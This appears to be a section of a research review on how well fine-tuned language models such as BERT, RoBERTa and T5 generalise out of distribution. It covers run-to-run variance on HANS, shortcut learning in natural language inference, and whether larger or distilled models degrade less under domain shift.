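### Variation between training runs

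A single training run does not reliably show how a model behaves on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT Base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test examples | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | about 84 | 84.8 |
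| HANS, not entailed, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, not entailed, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, not entailed, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0 | 19 | 66 |

The MNLI scores do not show this spread. On lexical overlap, the standard deviation between runs is 12 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). Even with five runs of each model, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points.

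The earlier BERT score of 16% on these pairs was about one standard deviation below the mean. That run's complete failure on subject-object swaps was also atypical. BERT still outperforms ESIM on lexical overlap, since even the worst of the 100 runs scored 5% and ESIM scored 1%, but the gap ranges from 4 to 54 points across runs.

The benefit of longer fine-tuning also looks smaller when compared with the 100 runs, which averaged about 57% across the six parts of HANS after only three passes through the data. The gain from that average to 62.5% is about six points instead of nearly nine, as far as the two teams' set-ups are comparable.

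McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis in which runs that did well on lexical overlap and runs that failed lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The runs may therefore have learned different strategies rather than the same strategy with varying success.

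Methods designed to remove shortcuts do not necessarily make results more stable. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuned BERT Base scores 9.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap, while its own method scores 54.3% but with a spread of 18.9 points over three runs.

Results on ordinary test sets vary less between training runs, but still enough to hide small differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT Base and BERT Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT Base and 2.24 for BERT Large. With that much variation, a gap of two or three points between single runs of BERT Large and another model, like several in Hendrycks and colleagues' tables, could easily be due to chance.

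### What HANS implies for ordinary domain shift

A model can rely on the overlap shortcut and still transfer well to new genres. MNLI used the same crowdsourcing procedure for all ten genres, and McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this procedure, rather than any one genre, makes counterexamples to the shortcut rare. If so, the shortcut works about as well on letters as on telephone conversations. This would help explain why ESIM loses almost no accuracy across genres but gets nearly every non-entailed HANS pair wrong.

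A low HANS score also does not necessarily mean large losses on ordinary text, because the pairs that defeat the shortcut may be rare there too. Gupta and colleagues warn that challenge sets may not reflect typical shifts such as a change of genre. In their study, the best models no longer showed large drops on fourteen ordinary splits, but the top scores were only about 70% on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS and 50.9% on PAWS. Tu and colleagues also caution that results from challenge sets may not generalise to other kinds of shift.

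The mechanism may apply to domain shift better than the scores do. A labelled dataset can contain a few examples that resemble the new domain, such as unusually short reviews in IMDb, and a pretrained model might learn more from them than an LSTM does. That would fit BERT's advantage on SST-2, but testing it would require retraining both models without the short reviews. Higher-quality labelled data can also help directly. Gupta and colleagues trained a T5 model on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, and found no large drop on any part of HANS, although the model's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

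### Shortcuts in current language models

Much larger models still benefit from shortcuts in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from the test pairs and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy eight language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept:

share kept = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote examples to fool strong models. To rule out memorised test items, the experimenters also used 368 new pairs based on recent text. On these, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy when the pairs were written in MNLI's style than when they were written without its usual cues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on MNLI and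 ANLI (43% and 38%), but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

How much a shortcut matters also depends on the model. On *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, a simple rule that checks only for word overlap and negation phrases scores 71.8%. When the models were rescored on items where the overlap shortcut does not help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because Llama3-70B had gained more from the shortcut. New training can also introduce shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models on data in which an irrelevant feature, such as the presence of a date, marked the correct answers. Raising the share of such examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some mathematics tasks it made little difference or even helped.

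## Whether larger pretrained models degrade less

BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base and usually scores higher on text from its training source. Studies disagree about whether its scores also drop less on text from other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues found no benefit from size, Calderon and colleagues found that larger models have smaller drops, and Liu, Kumar and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on the task.

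A larger model can do better by having a higher OOD score, a smaller source drop, or higher effective robustness, meaning a higher OOD score than its ID score predicts. Often only the OOD score improves. After training on CNN articles, BERT Large scores 13.1 points higher than BERT Base on the Daily Mail, but its source drop is slightly larger (7.4 points against 6.6).

| Study | Models | Test | Measure | Result for larger models |
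|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | BERT Base and Large (110 and 340 million parameters), several ALBERT sizes | Ordinary shifts in four tasks | Source drop | No smaller, and sometimes larger (17.1 → 24.7 from headlines to MSRpar) |
| Awadalla and colleagues | BERT and GPT-2 in several sizes | SQuAD to 15 other question sets | Effective robustness | No strong correlation with size |
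| Liu, Kumar and colleagues | Five BERT models with 2 to 24 layers | Sentiment, inference, question answering | OOD score at equal ID score | Higher on average in sentiment, unchanged in the other two, lower from SST-2 to IMDb |
| Calderon and colleagues | RoBERTa Base and Large (125 and 355 million) | Changes of topic or genre | Average drop | Smaller: 3.46 → 2.97 in sentiment, 2.63 → 1.48 in inference, 0.86 → 0.29 in question answering |
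| Tu and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa, Base and Large | HANS | Accuracy | Higher: 62.5 → 71.4 for BERT, 74.1 → 77.1 for RoBERTa |
| Gupta and colleagues | 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion | Tests of basic skills | Accuracy | Usually higher, but the gains level off |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies use different measures. HANS accuracy is a score on new examples, a drop from source accuracy also depends on the starting score, and two of the studies compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Most of the results are consistent with larger models doing better on new text mainly because they do better on all text. The exceptions are news similarity, the shift from SST-2 to IMDb, and HANS.

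### BERT Base and BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to expect larger language models to degrade less, because larger image classifiers have smaller gaps between ID and OOD accuracy. Neither BERT nor ALBERT shows this pattern in their plot. The next table averages their published scores for the two BERT models within each group of shifts. The averages were calculated for this report, and a negative drop is a gain.

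| Shifts | Base, OOD score | Large, OOD score | Base, average drop | Large, average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both directions | 87.6 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Restaurant cuisines, all twelve | 90.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Caption similarity, both directions | 87.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| News similarity, both directions | 71.5 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, both directions | 49.3 | 62.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
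| Telephone to letters and face-to-face | 81.6 | 84.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

BERT Large has the higher OOD score in five of the six groups, but its average drop is not smaller in any group. Harder target domains cannot explain this in the first five groups, because each domain there is used equally often as source and target. In reading comprehension, BERT Large gains more than 13 points on the new outlet and about as many on the old one, so the drop stays the same.

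News similarity is the only group in which the larger model scores lower on the new text. BERT Large scores 6.3 points lower than BERT Base when trained on headlines and tested on MSRpar, and 1.3 points lower in the opposite direction, although its in-domain score is higher in both cases. Size alone is probably not the cause, because RoBERTa Large has the same number of layers and the smallest drops of the three models in both directions. An unlucky training run may be the cause, but one score per model is not enough to confirm it.

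### Distillation

DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, loses 10.2 points when the text shifts from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base loses 6.6. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that distillation can reduce robustness, and they warn that testing compressed models only on familiar text may hide this loss of robustness.

The warning is reasonable, but the reading scores are poor evidence that DistilBERT transfers worse than BERT Base, because both models lose an average of 1.5 points over the two transfer directions. Distillation did make DistilBERT worse at the reading task, where it trails BERT Base by an average of about ten points both on the outlet it trained on and on the other one.

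The inference results support the claim somewhat better. DistilBERT is 3.9 points behind BERT Base on telephone conversations, 4.8 behind on face-to-face conversations and 6.7 behind on letters. On restaurant reviews, however, DistilBERT has a smaller drop or a larger gain than BERT Base in nine of the twelve transfers between cuisines, and it averages 91.6% on the new cuisines compared with BERT Base's 90.5%. The test sets appear to be small, so that lead could be due to chance.

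DistilBERT's disadvantage is clearest in detecting text from another source. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of outside texts, DistilBERT wrongly flags 42.5% of film reviews on average, compared with 33.0% for BERT Base, and it does worse on all five outside sources. The AUROC, which is the probability that an outside text gets a higher anomaly score than a film review, is 83.1% for DistilBERT, 88.1% for BERT Base and 88.4% for BERT Large, so Large barely improves on Base.

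DistilBERT is also half as deep as BERT Base, so none of these comparisons separates the effect of distillation from that of size. Separating them would require a six-layer BERT of the same width, pretrained without a teacher.

### Smaller drops from higher accuracy

Calderon and colleagues find that larger fine-tuned models generally have smaller performance drops under domain shift, especially in classification. Differences in difficulty between target domains cancel out in their average drop, but the drop is measured in raw points, which tends to make it smaller as scores approach 100%.

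The probit scale gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement comes from the higher starting score. For inference, the calculation is:

1. RoBERTa Base falls from 85.76 to 83.13, a probit drop of Φ⁻¹(0.8576) − Φ⁻¹(0.8313) ≈ 0.11.
2. RoBERTa Large starts at 89.29, or 1.242 on the probit scale. The same drop would take it to about 1.132.
3. Φ(1.132) = 0.871, so its expected score is 87.1. The measured score is 87.8.

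The table repeats this for the other two tasks. Scores are F1, and the expected scores are the author's calculations.

| Task | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large | Large, expected on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.1 → 91.7 | 95.8 → 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Inference | 85.8 → 83.1 | 89.3 → 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Question answering | 74.0 → 73.2 | 82.0 → 81.7 | 81.3 |

RoBERTa Large scores 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on new domains than expected from its in-domain accuracy. That higher in-domain accuracy accounts for roughly 85% to 95% of its lead over RoBERTa Base on new domains. The rest might be a real gain in effective robustness, but it is small enough to come from chance or from the choice of scale, since there is no fitted trend for these shifts.

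Larger models do not always have smaller drops in this benchmark either. The four DeBERTa models, a later family of BERT-type transformers, have 70, 142, 184 and 435 million parameters, and their average drops in question answering are 1.06, 0.64, 0.19 and 0.44 points respectively. The largest also scores four points below the next largest within domains. It scored 79.8 rather than 74.5 on a version of the data with a varying share of unanswerable questions, so its lower score may reflect poor training rather than a limit of its size.

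Larger models also degrade about as much as the average on aspect-based sentiment, the hardest task in the benchmark. The seven fine-tuned models lose an average of 23.0 points, while the two largest, RoBERTa Large and DeBERTa Large, lose 23.9 and 21.8. In ordinary sentiment analysis, RoBERTa Large has a smaller average drop than RoBERTa Base, but its worst target drop is slightly larger, at 19.8 points compared with 19.2.

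Changing how a model is fine-tuned can reduce the drop as much as using a larger model. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the vectors that a transformer stores for each word piece to suit the source domain. Calderon and colleagues kept these vectors fixed in RoBERTa Base. Its average sentiment drop fell from 3.46 to 2.96 points, nearly matching RoBERTa Large's 2.97, and its worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0. RoBERTa Large still scored 0.6 points higher on the new domains. Fixing the vectors helped less on the inference task, where the drop fell to 2.27 points, compared with 1.48 for RoBERTa Large.

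### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Liu, Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of model size the same way they tested pretraining data, by comparing OOD scores at the same ID score. Their five BERT models were Tiny, Small, Medium, Base and Large, ranging from 2 layers and vectors of 128 numbers to 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Larger models needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy on all three tasks. At equal in-distribution accuracy, their average out-of-distribution score was clearly higher in sentiment analysis but about the same in natural language inference and question answering. A larger natural language inference model therefore does better on new text, but only by about as much as expected from its higher in-distribution score.

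Even in sentiment, the benefit is uneven across model sizes. BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base until the models reached about 92% on IMDb. Below that level, the BERT Large models had trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, and Liu, Kumar and colleagues suspect that their training was unstable. A comparison of only Base and Large could miss a benefit that appears between Tiny and Base. This may be one reason Hendrycks and colleagues found no benefit, and RoBERTa Large barely exceeds its expected sentiment score.

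The shift from SST-2 to IMDb differs from the average result. Larger models score higher on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so effective robustness falls as models get larger. Liu, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the greater length of IMDb reviews. They think more layers do not help a model trained on short texts handle long ones.

The same effect is milder in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. BERT Large leads BERT Base by 1.7 points on SST-2 (93.6% to 91.9%) but by only 0.8 on IMDb (88.3% to 87.5%). If its accuracy had dropped by as much as BERT Base's on the probit scale, BERT Large would have scored 89.9% on IMDb. However, a transformer of this size can overcome the difference in length. RoBERTa Large also trained on SST-2's short remarks and scored 92.8% on IMDb, so its different pretraining evidently helped where additional layers did not.

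For question answering, Awadalla and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of several sizes on SQuAD and found no strong correlation between number of parameters and average effective robustness on 15 other datasets. Comparing sizes within each family holds the architecture and pretraining text nearly constant.

Size may still have helped, because effective robustness leaves out any gain that a higher SQuAD score predicts. Most points in the plot come from single training runs, so variation between runs could obscure a weak relationship. But six runs of RoBERTa Large had nearly the same average effective robustness, so this variation is unlikely to hide a strong one.

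Size may matter more when a model has few labelled examples. Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned models to generate answers using only 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, each with over a billion parameters, were more robust than the smaller models trained this way. The comparison included no T5 or BART model of similar size, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of the GPT design. Calderon and colleagues found mixed trends among Llama 2 models given examples only in a prompt, though performance drops seemed to shrink with size.

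### Rare counterexamples

Size helps most clearly on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Tu and colleagues averaged five training runs for each model, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations across those runs.

| Test set | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.2) | 87.4 (0.2) | 89.1 (0.1) |
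| HANS | 62.5 (3.4) | 71.4 (0.6) | 74.1 (0.9) | 77.1 (1.6) |
| Quora pairs | 90.8 (0.3) | 91.3 (0.3) | 91.5 (0.2) | 89.0 (3.1) |
| PAWS | 36.1 (0.8) | 40.1 (1.8) | 42.6 (1.9) | 39.5 (4.8) |

On HANS, BERT Large scores 8.9 points higher than BERT Base, and RoBERTa Large scores 3.0 points higher than RoBERTa Base. Both differences are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. How a model is pretrained has at least as large an effect. RoBERTa Base scores 11.6 points higher than BERT Base, which is about the same size, and 2.7 points higher than BERT Large, which has more than twice as many parameters.

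McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT Base showed that MultiNLI accuracy is a poor predictor of HANS accuracy. There is therefore no usable trend to compare the larger models against, which makes it hard to say how much of the HANS gain counts as effective robustness.

The gain fits the finding that larger models learn more from fewer labelled examples. MultiNLI contains only a few hundred non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap. A model that learns more from each of them should improve a lot on HANS and very little on ordinary genres, where such pairs are rare. When Tu and colleagues removed high-overlap counterexamples from the training data, RoBERTa Large degraded slightly less than the other models. It is the largest of them, but it is also one of the two pretrained on the most text, so its size is only one possible reason.

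Larger models do not consistently do better on PAWS. BERT Large scores 4.0 points higher than BERT Base, but RoBERTa Large scores 3.1 points lower than RoBERTa Base. RoBERTa Large's runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. It also scores 2.5 points lower than RoBERTa Base on the ordinary Quora pairs, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to the same variance. All four models score below 50% on PAWS, so any benefit of size is far too small to solve the problem.

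### Models with up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models. The largest of their 19 fine-tuned models, OPT-13B, has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest OPT model and over 200 times as many as T5-Small.

On many ordinary shifts, using a larger model could no longer help much. On most of the fourteen splits judged uninformative, even a small model was accurate, and its performance barely dropped on the new text.

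The model with the smallest drop can be small and relatively inaccurate. In paraphrase detection, OPT-125M lost the least when moving from Quora questions to Twitter posts, falling from 88.8% to 85.6%. It was one of the smallest models and scored near the bottom on the Quora questions. Choosing a model by its drop alone would have meant picking OPT-125M over more accurate models.

Larger models had more room to improve on CheckList, a method for testing the basic skills a task requires. Some tests are simple cases that any competent model should get right. Others make an irrelevant change, such as a typo, and check that the prediction stays the same, or make a relevant change and check that the prediction changes too. Gupta and colleagues used 53 such tests for recognising duplicate questions. Nearly all their models scored above 89% on the standard Quora test set, but CheckList accuracy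 was as low as 51% for OPT-125M.

Larger models generally did better on these tests, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next. No model scored above 60% on seven of the tests, which cover five skills. T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters did better than smaller T5 models, but two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and TüLU 2, did not improve on T5-11B. These tests measure specific skills rather than transfer to a new source, so a low score does not predict a large drop on ordinary text.

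The largest models did well on only one of the three parts of HANS. After training on SNLI, T5-11B scored 98.9% on the lexical overlap pairs, which include the subject and object swaps that BERT Base often got wrong. The best scores on the other two parts were about 70%. T5's pretraining also included labelled tasks, so its success on lexical overlap can't be attributed to size alone.
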